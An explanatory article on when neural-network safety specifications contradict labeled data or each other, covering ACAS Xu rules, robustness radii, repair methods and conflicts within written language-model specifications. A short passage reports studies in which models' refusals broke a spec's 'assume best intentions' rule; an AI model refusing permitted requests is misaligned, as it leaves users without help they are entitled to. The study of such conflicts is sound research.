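# Safety specifications that contradict labeled data or each other

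## What makes a specification impossible for every network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. When a network steers an aircraft or reads medical scans, fitting the examples is not enough, so engineers also write rules that its outputs must obey. They then try to prove that the network obeys the rules and, where it does not, change the parameters until it does. But two rules may require incompatible outputs for the same input, or a rule may forbid the output given in the training data. In either case, no function can meet both requirements, so a larger network or longer training does not help.

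### Data, rules and specifications

Labeled data are pairs of an input and its correct answer, such as an image of a handwritten digit and the label "7". A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, here the ten digits. Neural classifiers usually compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. A specification is a set of rules that a network's outputs must obey on stated inputs. For example, it might list situations in which a collision-avoidance system must not rank flying straight ahead as its worst option.

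Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, define a rule (they write "property") as a pair (X, Y), where X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of outputs allowed there. A network f satisfies the rule if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, and it satisfies a specification if it satisfies every rule in that specification. One of their examples comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. X contains the encounters in which the other aircraft is distant and slow. Y contains the score vectors in which at least one other advisory scores at least as high as "clear of conflict". Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues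 (2021), in *SpecRepair*, list a companion rule on the same X, which requires that the score of "clear of conflict" not exceed 1500. Many score vectors meet both requirements, so the two rules are compatible.

Rules like these are pointwise, meaning an engineer can check them on one input at a time. A relational rule compares the outputs for two or more inputs. Monotonicity is the standard example. If two loan applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more must not get the lower score. A single applicant's score can't violate this rule, so in the formal version X has to contain pairs of inputs and Y the allowed pairs of outputs.

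Robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input don't change the predicted class, can be pointwise or relational. The robustness radius is the distance around an example within which the class must not change. In the pointwise version that Boetius and colleagues use, X is the ball of that radius around a labeled example and Y contains the score vectors in which the labeled class scores highest, so the label is part of the specification. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) uses a relational version, which requires every input in the ball to get the same class as the example at its center, whatever that class is. A network that classifies every 7 as a 2 violates the pointwise version but can still satisfy the relational one.

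### Contradiction, architecture and training

A specification is contradictory only if no function satisfies it, either alone or together with the labels it must respect. Fixing a contradiction requires changing the rules or the data. A network may also violate a specification that some function satisfies. This can happen because no network of the chosen architecture computes such a function, in which case a different architecture is needed. It can also happen because training did not find suitable parameters that exist, and then a better search may find them.

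A network can be too small to meet a consistent specification, and its failure is easy to mistake for a contradiction in the specification. Suppose a network must output the correct label on every training example and everywhere within a given radius of it. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) measure the difficulty by a ratio ρ, the radius divided by half the smallest distance between two differently labeled examples. Above ρ = 1, the balls around some differently labeled examples overlap, so no function can meet the requirement. Below 1, a function exists, and the question is how big a network must be to compute it. They proved that for N examples with d input coordinates, there is a dataset that needs at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) neurons in the first hidden layer. With 784 coordinates (the pixel count of a 28-by-28 image), at least 785 examples, and ρ = 0.9, that means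 at least 636 neurons. A network with 600 neurons in that layer fails on such a dataset regardless of its depth or training time, even though the specification is consistent.

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) proves that, with enough depth, a network of width d + 6 can robustly memorize any dataset with ρ below 1. It also proves that for a given smaller width, there are datasets that no network of that width can robustly memorize, whatever its depth. The constants in this second result are loose, so at width 4 it applies only to datasets with more than about 23 million examples.

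The case ρ = 1 is borderline. Balls that exclude their own surface then touch without overlapping, so a function that jumps at the point of contact satisfies the requirement. Kim and colleagues show that no continuous function does. A network built from ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero) computes a continuous function in exact arithmetic, so its architecture prevents it from meeting the requirement.

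An experiment by Boetius and colleagues separates failures caused by a model's architecture from failures caused by its training. The models had to predict the position of a number in a sorted list of 190,000 integers, under rules that capped the error at 100 positions. The rules are consistent, since a function that looks up the nearest entry satisfies them. But each model was a straight line covering one part of the list. A line's largest error on an interval falls at an endpoint, so the researchers could replace infinitely many constraints with two per rule and use a solver that finds a valid line whenever one exists. The solver succeeded in 72 percent of cases. In the other 28 percent, no line satisfied the rules with the small safety margin that the solver required. SpecRepair, the repair method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, retrains by gradient descent and succeeded in 58 percent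 of cases. It therefore missed an existing valid line in 14 percent of cases, though it was limited to two rounds of repair. Checking only the endpoints doesn't work for deep networks, because their worst violation can lie anywhere inside the input set.

### Why some network can usually satisfy a consistent specification

A network with a single hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) domain as closely as desired. This is the classical universal approximation theorem, from 1989. If a continuous function satisfies a set of pointwise rules by some margin, a network that approximates it closely enough satisfies them too.

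A network may obey a rule, though, without having a proof of it that is quick to compute. A common proof method, interval bounds, starts with a range for each input coordinate and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. The resulting range always contains the true outputs but is often too wide. For x − x with x between 0 and 1, the method gives the range −1 to 1 because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two small networks that compute the same function, with outputs between 0 and 1. Interval bounds recover that range for one network but give 0 to 1.5 for the other. The networks that ordinary universal approximation guarantees might all be ones whose interval bounds are too wide to prove the rule.

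Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function f on a compact set and every error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, on every box in that set, lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on the box. Their construction cuts f into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice out of small bumps on a fine grid. The interval method can lose precision on at most four slices at a time, and by no more than the slice's height on each.

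Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to a broad class of activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, and applied it to classifiers. Let f be a continuous function that assigns one class when its output is below 0.5 and another class otherwise. Suppose f is robust on a set of examples and never outputs exactly 0.5 within the radius of any of them. Then there is a network that agrees with f on all the examples and whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds. This is because the output of f stays at least some positive distance δ′ from 0.5 within those radii, and the theorem gives a network whose interval bounds are off by less than δ′, so the bounds cannot cross the threshold.

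These results assume continuity, a bounded input region, exact real-number arithmetic and a gap around the decision boundary. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed the continuity and exact-arithmetic assumptions in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. They proved that a floating-point network can match any target function, continuous or not, on the finitely many numbers a computer can represent between −1 and 1, exactly up to the rounding of the function's values. The interval bounds are exact as well.

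These theorems do not provide a practical method for building a network. Wang and colleagues' construction grows exponentially with the size of the domain, and they showed that no efficient construction exists under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Closely approximating a function that satisfies a relational rule also does not always guarantee that the network satisfies it. For example, a network within δ of an increasing function can still decrease slightly in places, so monotonicity needs a separate argument.

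Despite the existence theorems, provably robust networks remain far less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, Hwang and colleagues report accuracy above 99 percent for ordinary networks and below 63 percent for the best provably robust ones. Baader and colleagues argue that if a satisfactory network exists but the search for an equally good, certifiable one fails, then either the candidate lacked capacity or the optimizer did not succeed. That is right, but the argument assumes that a function with the desired properties exists, which the theorems do not establish. If labels and radii clash somewhere in the data, no such function exists, and part of the missing accuracy is out of reach for any network.

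### Labels as constraints or as a loss

Labels can act as hard constraints. Each labeled example then becomes a rule whose X contains only that input and whose Y allows only the labeled class. If another rule forbids that class at that input, the whole problem is infeasible, and an exact solver will report this.

Most training treats labels more gently, through a loss: a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels, and that training tries to make small. Boetius and colleagues formulate repair in this way. With θ for the parameters and J for a measure of performance such as the training loss, the problem is:

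minimize J(θ), subject to f_θ(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

Suppose the data label an image "7", and a rule demands the class "1" throughout a region that contains this image. With hard labels there is no solution. With a loss there is one: the network outputs "1", J rises slightly, and accuracy drops by one example. Nobody gets a warning. (Two rules that contradict each other are another matter, because then no θ meets the constraints, however the labels enter.)

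A drop in accuracy is not a reliable sign that a specification contradicts the labels, since consistent specifications can cause one too. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired a digit classifier with a test accuracy of 97.8 percent to make it robust around chosen images. Median accuracy afterwards was 96.0 percent when they repaired it for one image at a time and 93.1 percent when they repaired it for ten together. A conflict between the specifications and the labels could cause such a drop, but so could retraining that disturbed correct outputs elsewhere, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which happened.

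The usual approach to the constrained problem is counterexample-guided repair. It starts from a trained network and searches X for a counterexample, an input on which the output falls outside Y. It then adds a constraint for that input, retrains the network to meet all the constraints collected so far while keeping J low, and searches again. The loop ends when a verifier, a program that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, finds none. Boetius and colleagues could not establish that the loop always ends for deep networks. In SpecRepair, the retraining step adds a penalty to the loss for each counterexample and keeps doubling the penalty's weight while the violation persists. If two rules clash at an input and the search returns that input for both, the penalty weights will keep doubling until time runs out. The failed repairs that Boetius and colleagues observed ended either in a timeout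 or with counterexamples that retraining could not remove. Repairs with a contradictory specification would fail in the same ways, so these outcomes alone do not reveal whether a specification is contradictory.

### What a constant classifier satisfies

A loan classifier that ignores its input and approves everyone is robust at every radius in the relational sense. It satisfies non-strict monotonicity, under which a higher income must not lower the score but need not raise it. It also satisfies individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people, and demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, since every group's rate is 100 percent. Because this classifier, though useless, meets all these requirements at once, no collection of such rules can contradict itself, however many rules it contains and however large the radii.

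A contradiction requires something that forces two outputs to differ. Usually the labels do this, because the data contain one applicant who repaid and another who defaulted. Strict monotonicity would also do it, as would two pointwise rules that prescribe different classes for different inputs. So a claim that robustness contradicts fairness, for example, is incomplete without something that forces the outputs to differ.

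Conflicting labels do not make a robustness specification impossible if the rule permits ties between classes. In the pointwise robustness rule of Boetius and colleagues, the labeled class must score at least as high as every other class. A network that outputs zero for every class on every input therefore satisfies the rule around every example, even if the same image appears in the data both as a 7 and as a 1. Baader and colleagues count a class as the prediction only if its score is strictly the highest. Under that definition, the all-zero network predicts no class, and no network can satisfy the rule for the doubly labeled image. Requiring a fixed margin between the top score and the rest has the same effect. When a solver finds a solution to a specification that clearly should have none, it makes sense to check first whether the rule permits ties.

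## Rules that overlap in the input space and demand incompatible outputs

Two pointwise rules can conflict only at an input that both cover, so a whole specification can be checked one input at a time. Some function satisfies the specification if and only if every input x has an output that lies in Y for every rule (X, Y) whose X contains x. When every input has such an output, a function can pick one at each input independently, because no pointwise rule relates the outputs at different inputs.

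The same test applies to labels, since a labeled example is a rule that covers a single input. The test therefore also gives the smallest number of examples a function can get wrong while obeying the rules, which is the number of examples whose label the rules forbid. Every function that obeys the rules gets all of those wrong, and at least one of them gets no others wrong, provided no input appears twice with different labels.

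Engineers often write X as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. The overlap of several boxes is also a box. For each measurement, its lower limit is the highest of the boxes' lower limits, and its upper limit is the lowest of their upper limits. If the lower limit is above the upper limit for any measurement, the boxes have no input in common.

The ACAS Xu rules are a good place to try this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proposed ten of them to try out a verifier, and each rule applies to some of the 45 networks. One of these networks handles encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time remains before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Five of the first six rules apply to it:

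| The other aircraft is | Distance in feet | The network must |
|---|---|---|
| near, approaching from the left | 250 to 400 | advise "strong right" |
| directly ahead, flying toward | 1,500 to 1,800 | not advise "clear of conflict" |
| directly ahead, flying away more slowly | 1,500 to 1,800 | not advise "clear of conflict" |
| far away and not ahead | 12,000 to 62,000 | advise "clear of conflict" |
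| distant and much slower | at least 55,948 | score "clear of conflict" at 1,500 or less |

The two rules for 1,500 to 1,800 feet cover opposite headings, so they share no input. Only the last two rows overlap, and they are compatible. ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score, so a network that scores "clear of conflict" at 1,000 and every other advisory higher satisfies both.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

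Boxes have a convenient property: if every two of them overlap, they all share a point. Outputs are less cooperative. Suppose three rules cover the same input of a classifier with scores y0, y1 and y2:

- y0 < y1
- y1 < y2
- y2 < y0

Any two of the three rules are compatible. The scores (1, 2, 3) satisfy the top two, (3, 1, 2) satisfy the bottom two, and (2, 3, 1) satisfy the top and bottom rules. All three together would require y0 < y0. They form a minimal conflict, since removing any one makes the rest satisfiable.

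Larger rings work the same way. With five advisories, five comparisons can form a ring in which any four are compatible, so a tool that checks every pair, triple and quadruple of rules misses the conflict. The tool has to check all the rules active at an input together.

### Order graphs and self-correcting networks

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, built this test into the network. Their rules, called safe-ordering constraints, each pair an input condition that a program can decide with a condition on the order of the scores, made of comparisons like y0 < y1 joined by "and" and "or". They assume that no two scores tie, which rules out the all-zero network. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules have this form. The exception is the rule with the threshold of 1,500, which limits the value of a score rather than the order of the scores.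 They also reverse the ACAS Xu convention, so that the highest score is chosen.

Comparisons joined only by "and" can be represented as an order graph, with one node per class and an arrow from class i to class j whenever the rules require y_j < y_i. The comparisons are satisfiable exactly when the graph has no cycle. A cycle would imply y_i < y_i, which is impossible. Without a cycle, one can list the classes so that every arrow points down the list, then assign scores in descending order. The three rules above give the arrows 1 → 0, 2 → 1 and 0 → 2, which form a cycle.

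A self-correcting network is an ordinary network with one extra layer at the end. For each input, the layer works as follows:

1. It finds the rules whose input condition holds. If the network's scores already satisfy all of them, it passes the scores on unchanged.
2. Otherwise it combines the active rules and expands the "or"s into a list of alternatives, each a plain set of comparisons.
3. It puts the alternatives that let the network's top class stay on top at the head of the list.
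4. It draws the order graph of each alternative in turn and stops at the first one without a cycle.
5. It hands the network's existing scores out again in an order that fits this graph. If every graph has a cycle, it abstains.

One of their examples uses the rule that "clear of conflict" (class 0) must not rank last. The network outputs the scores 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500 for classes 0 to 4, so class 0 ranks last. The layer picks the alternative y2 < y0 and can return 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which are the same scores reordered. Class 1 is still the prediction.

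Leino and colleagues proved three guarantees. The network's output satisfies the active rules wherever some score vector does, and the network abstains exactly where none does. The network also keeps the original top class whenever the rules allow a score vector with that class on top. If the rules forbid the original top class, the prediction changes, whether or not it was correct.

Checking the rules is hard mainly because some can be satisfied in several ways. "Clear of conflict must not rank last" means that it must beat at least one of four other advisories, so this single rule has four alternatives. Ten such rules active at once would have 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million. Deciding whether general ordering constraints are satisfiable is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. On randomly generated rules, though, adding rules or alternatives hardly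 slowed the layer down, and on every benchmark it added less than a millisecond per input. It was fast because it could stop at the first graph without a cycle. Contradictory inputs take longer because the layer must rule out every combination before it abstains.

A high violation rate does not indicate a contradiction. Leino and colleagues also ran tests on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes that form 20 groups of five. Their rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group. An ordinary network broke it on about 98 percent of inputs. The self-correcting version never broke it, and it lost no accuracy because the rule restricts only which classes rank second to fifth.

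Their example of a real contradiction is much harder to notice. It has a single numeric input, x, and two rules: y0 < y1 wherever x ≤ 0.5, and y1 < y0 wherever x ≥ 0.5. The rules clash only at x = 0.5. Random test inputs will practically never land on that point, but comparing the bounds of the two input sets finds it immediately. The self-correcting network abstains at x = 0.5 and answers everywhere else. An abstention isn't much help to an unmanned aircraft mid-encounter, so it makes sense to test the rules for overlap before flight.

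### What the rules cost on ACAS Xu

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one of their rules. Leino and colleagues added the correcting layer to each and measured accuracy on 5,000 randomly sampled inputs per network. They compared the results with ART, a training method from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019). ART computes bounds on the outputs over each rule's whole input box and turns the worst possible violation into a loss. If that loss reaches zero, the network provably obeys the rules. During training, ART also keeps splitting the boxes (the "refinement" in the table), because smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

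| Method | Of the 36 unsafe networks, safe afterwards | Their mean accuracy | Mean accuracy on the 9 already safe networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correcting layer | 36 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ART, as Leino and colleagues report it | 36 | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| ART with refinement, as Lin and colleagues report it | 36 | 96.10% | 96.25% |
| ART without refinement, as Lin and colleagues report it | 34 | 94.45% | 94.29% |

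The 94.4 percent figure seems to come from the version without refinement, which did not make all 36 networks safe. The version that made them all safe had a mean accuracy of 96.10 percent, so the fair gap is about four points rather than nearly six.

The rules did not force either gap. The real training data are not public, so the labels for the sampled inputs came from the original networks, which therefore score 100 percent. The correcting layer changes a network's prediction only where the rules forbid it, so the corrected network's accuracy equals the share of labels that the rules allow. This is also the highest accuracy that any function obeying the rules can reach. That accuracy was 100.0 percent, so the rules forbade almost none of the sampled labels (none at all, according to Leino and colleagues), and ART's loss of accuracy must have another source.

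The architecture is one possible explanation. The correcting layer can make the scores jump between neighboring inputs, which ART's networks cannot do, so perhaps no network of ART's kind could have matched it. But this is probably not the general explanation, because ART also lost 3.75 points on average on the nine networks that were safe from the start, which had the same architecture and 100 percent accuracy. The remaining possibilities are the training itself and the requirement that ART's bounds be tight enough to prove safety, which is stricter than requiring the network to be safe.

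Results were similar on the Collision Detection benchmark, in which a network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has 500 rules, each a robustness radius around one input. The original network satisfied 328 of them, and ART reached 481 with 96.8 percent accuracy. The correcting layer satisfied all 500 with 99.9 percent accuracy, so the 19 rules that ART missed were not impossible to satisfy.

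However, ACAS Xu could hardly have revealed a forced loss. The networks supplied their own labels, so a label can break a rule only where the network itself does. Katz and colleagues found 35 networks that broke the rule against ranking "clear of conflict" last, but that rule allows any advisory to rank first, so it never forbids a label. They proved all but two of the rules that do restrict the top-ranked advisory, for every network those rules covered. Their verifier timed out on one of the two and found a violation of the other. Each of these two rules applies to a single network, so a rule could have forbidden a sampled label in at most two of the 45 networks.

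The rule that failed requires the network to advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" after a "weak left" advisory when the vertical separation is large. At the input where it failed, the network also disagreed with the large lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks are meant to compress. A label taken from the network at that input would contradict the rule because the label is wrong, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of the "never last" rule reflect the networks' strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers later accepted this behavior, and in that case the rule was too strict. It is still a standard target for repair. Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 networks to satisfy it, also using the original networks' scores in place of the missing data.

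### Rules that only a discontinuous function satisfies

A continuous network can't satisfy both of the rules that clash at x = 0.5, even after changing "x ≥ 0.5" to "x > 0.5". With that change, every input has allowed scores, so the overlap test finds no conflict. But y0 − y1 would have to be negative at 0.5 and positive at every larger x. If the difference is continuous, its value at 0.5 is a limit of positive numbers, so it is at least zero. Leaving 0.5 out of both rules solves the problem, because y0 − y1 = x − 0.5 then satisfies both.

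A gap in the allowed outputs can make a specification impossible for any continuous function to satisfy, even when every input has an allowed output. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, and let the output be a steering command. An obstacle lies straight ahead, so a rule forbids every command strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. Two labels require an output of −1 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A function that outputs −1 up to the middle and 1 after it satisfies the rule and both labels. But a continuous function that fits the labels must output 0 somewhere, by the intermediate value theorem, and the rule forbids 0. ReLU networks with exact arithmetic are continuous, so no such network of any size satisfies the specification.

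The same argument works with many inputs and outputs, because a continuous function maps a connected set (one in a single piece) to a connected set. *Morphological Flow Matching* (2026) applies it to networks that generate data by transforming random noise. If the noise covers a connected space and the target data lie in two separate closed regions, no continuous map turns the noise exactly into the data.

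A theorem by the mathematician Ernest Michael, which *Universal Approximation of Parametric Optimization via Neural Networks* (2023) uses for a related problem, guarantees that a continuous choice exists if the set of allowed outputs is nonempty and convex at each input and varies with the input in a way that is lower hemicontinuous. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Lower hemicontinuity means that any output allowed at x has allowed outputs close to it at all inputs near x. The steering rule fails the convexity condition because it allows −1 and 1 but not their midpoint. The repaired rules at x = 0.5 have convex output sets but are not lower hemicontinuous, because they allow scores with y0 well below y1 at 0.5 but no scores near those immediately to the right.

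If the engineer suspends the steering rule on an interval of width w, a continuous network can cross the gap there. It has to climb from −0.5 to 0.5 within that interval, so its slope must reach at least 1/w somewhere. An exemption of width 0.01 needs a slope of 100. A network that steep reacts violently to small changes in its input, which is what robustness rules are there to prevent. The alternative is to let the output jump, either by reading off a class ("left" or "right") instead of a number or by adding a correcting layer. (Floating-point networks can jump too, as Hwang and colleagues proved.)

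### Written rules for language models

Companies that build language models also publish rules for them in ordinary prose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec's rules also overlap, but nobody can find the overlap by comparing limits, so researchers search for situations in which two rules conflict.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated many such situations. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence", and had language models write user requests that set the two values against each other. Including variants slanted toward one value, this produced more than 410,000 scenarios, which twelve models answered. For each scenario, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring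 it), and the researchers used these scales to rate all twelve answers automatically. They measured disagreement by the spread of the ratings and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, so the same specification applied to all five. Three of the twelve, including OpenAI's o3, judged by majority vote whether the five models' answers complied with it. All five answers failed in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the five barely disagreed, and in 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. In one kind of case, refusing a request broke the rule to "assume best intentions", and helping broke a safety rule.

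This is suggestive, but five failures don't show that a sixth answer would fail too. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and "failed" included answers they found ambiguous. The method can also miss conflicts, because models that all resolve a contradiction in the same way don't disagree. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing models from different vendors because models from the same family share biases.

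In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) applied something close to the overlap test to the text itself. They split the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition for when it applies and a required behavior. A language model then looked for pairs of conflicting rules with equal authority, since the document already settles conflicts between rules of unequal authority. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, argue that no response satisfies both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the researchers stopped requiring this evidence, the model reported 221 conflicts, of which three held up.

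In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to read. One rule forbids adding comments, and another requires the model to point out the false premise. In a second confirmed case, a law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, but the Model Spec requires the model to disclose it. A third case is less convincing. A parent who has put a child at risk asks for reassurance, which one rule permits ("may") and another forbids as flattery. Withholding the reassurance breaks neither rule, so this is not a contradiction under the overlap test.

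It is unclear how many conflicts such a search misses. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested whether two language models could identify which existing coding rules a new rule contradicted. One found nine of eleven planted conflicts and the other found five. In five attempts each, neither found a real conflict between two rules that shared no vocabulary. Xie and colleagues also define a conflict as a property of two rules, so their search does not cover sets of three rules that are compatible in pairs but impossible to satisfy together.

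## Robustness radii that reach into another class

Two pointwise robustness rules conflict exactly where the balls around two differently labeled examples overlap. The overlap test is simpler here than for rules that compare scores. Each rule that covers an input names a single class, so if every two of the rules agree, they all do, and checking pairs is enough. (Throughout, a classifier predicts a class only if its score is strictly the best, which rules out the tie loophole from the first section.)

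### Two examples on a line

Put an example labeled A at 0 and an example labeled B at 10, and give both the same radius r.

| r | Inputs that must be A | Inputs that must be B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 6 to 14 | satisfiable |
| 6 | −6 to 6 | 4 to 16 | conflict from 4 to 6 |
| 11 | −11 to 11 | −1 to 21 | conflict that includes both examples |

With a radius of 4, a function that outputs A below 5 and B from 5 upward satisfies both rules. With a radius of 6, no function satisfies both, but one that outputs A up to 6 and B beyond it still classifies both examples correctly and breaks only the robustness rule around 10. With a radius of 11, any function that obeys the rule around 0 must output A at 10, so it misclassifies the example there. That conflict would remain even if the example at 10 had no robustness rule.

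For any two differently labeled examples a and b at distance d, with balls that include their own surface:

- If r < d/2, the rules are compatible. An input x in both balls would give d ≤ dist(a, x) + dist(x, b) ≤ 2r < d, which is impossible.
- If d/2 ≤ r < d, the two robustness rules contradict each other at the midpoint, which is d/2 from both examples.
- If r ≥ d, the ball around a contains b, so the rule for a contradicts b's label.

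The argument for radii below d/2 uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for every distance measure. The argument for radii of d/2 and above requires a valid input midway between the two examples. Blending two images equally produces one, but there may be no sentence halfway between two sentences.

With unequal radii, the same reasoning gives r₁ + r₂ < d as the condition for compatibility. In the example, radii of 7 and 2 are compatible even though 7 is more than half the distance. Radii of 7 and 4 clash between 6 and 7, so shrinking one radius can be enough to remove a clash. A label alone is a rule with radius 0, so a robustness rule contradicts a neighbor's label only once r reaches d.

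When every example in a dataset has the same radius r, the rules are consistent if the separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, is greater than 2r.

### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct a classifier that satisfies all the rules when the classes are far enough apart. Its score for class i is the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and the lowest score wins:

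f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any set by at most t, so it changes each score by at most t/r (the scores are Lipschitz with constant 1/r). At an example with label y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is above 2, because the other classes are more than 2r away. Within distance r of the example, each score changes by at most 1, so the score for y is at most 1, every other score is above 1, and the prediction is still y.

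On the line with r = 4, the scores for A and B are 0 and 2.5 at the first example. At the edge of its ball they are 1 and 1.5, so A's score is still lower by 0.5. In general, the correct class's score inside the balls is lower than any other by at least d/r − 2, where d is the separation. A network that approximates every score to within less than half this gap makes the same predictions there. For two classes on a bounded input region, the theorem of Wang and colleagues from the first section also shows that there is a network whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds.

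If "class i" means only the training examples with that label, this classifier is the nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. It is robust on every training example, but the proof doesn't cover any other inputs. For the proof to cover new inputs, the classes have to include every input that could occur.

Yang and colleagues also count classes as sufficiently separated when they are exactly 2r apart, and there the proof has a small hole. The other scores are then only at least 2, so its last step shows that the score for y is no higher than the rest, which allows a tie. On the line with r = 5, both scores equal 1 at the midpoint. Both balls contain that point, so no other classifier would do better. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, avoid the problem by requiring a distance strictly above 2r. Leaving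 the surface out of the balls also works, even with continuous scores, which can simply cross where the balls touch. (Kim and colleagues' networks could not do this because they had to output the label itself as a number.)

Exact ties can occur in practice because image files usually store brightness in steps of 1/255. SVHN, one of the datasets below, has a separation of 24 steps, so a radius of exactly 12 steps is impossible to satisfy if the balls include their surface.

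Even when a robust classifier exists, a standard method may fail to find it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which one class is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 0.25 and the other over those from 0.5 to 1. The classes are 0.25 apart, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust at a radius of 0.1. A histogram classifier repeatedly halves intervals until none holds too many training examples, then predicts the majority class in each. The interval from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, and the classifier assigns it to the second class by default. The classifier is perfectly accurate, but every example between 0.15 and 0.25 is within 0.1 of the wrong prediction. If the classes are equally common, that is a fifth of all examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that nearest-neighbor classifiers become robust on such data as the number of examples grows.

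### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes). They used the maximum norm, in which the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training image, they used exact search to find the distance to the closest training image with a different label, then took the smallest of these distances. They did the same from test images to training images. As a control, they repeated the measurement with random labels.

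| Dataset | Usual radius | Separation of training images | Half of that | Smallest distance from a test image to a differently labeled training image | Separation of training images with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

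In all four datasets the usual radius is less than half the separation, so the robustness rules for the training images contradict neither each other nor the labels. Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the usual radius. Avoiding contradictions between the rules requires a separation of more than twice the radius, however, and SVHN's is only 1.5 times that minimum. The SVHN figure also depends on leaving out three of the 73,257 training images, including one that appears both as a 1 and as a 5 and would reduce the separation to zero. Yang and colleagues left out a handful of Restricted ImageNet images for similar reasons.

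These measurements suggest that clashes between labels and radii explain very little of the low accuracy of provably robust networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, a question the first section left open. They don't fully settle the question, because robustness on the test set depends on distances between pairs of test images, which Yang and colleagues did not report. But Yang and colleagues did train a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test set to see whether a robust one could exist. It reached 100 percent accuracy, and 99.99 percent against an attack that searches each ball for a misclassified input. An attack can miss such inputs, so this doesn't prove that the network is robust, but the attack should have succeeded more often if many balls with different labels overlapped.

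The results were much worse without access to the test set. Yang and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst inputs an attack can find in each ball. The network learned to satisfy most of the rules for its CIFAR-10 training images, withstanding the attack on about 93 percent of them, but it withstood the attack on only 44 percent of test images.

The control with random labels shows that the separation test is easy to pass. CIFAR-10 with random labels has a separation of 0.125, twice what the usual radius requires, and MNIST with random labels also passes (0.231, with 0.2 required). So a perfectly robust classifier exists for 50,000 photographs with meaningless labels, though it would be useless on new photographs. Passing the test mostly reflects how far apart any two images are in the maximum norm. On average, a CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its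 nearest differently labeled neighbor with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones.

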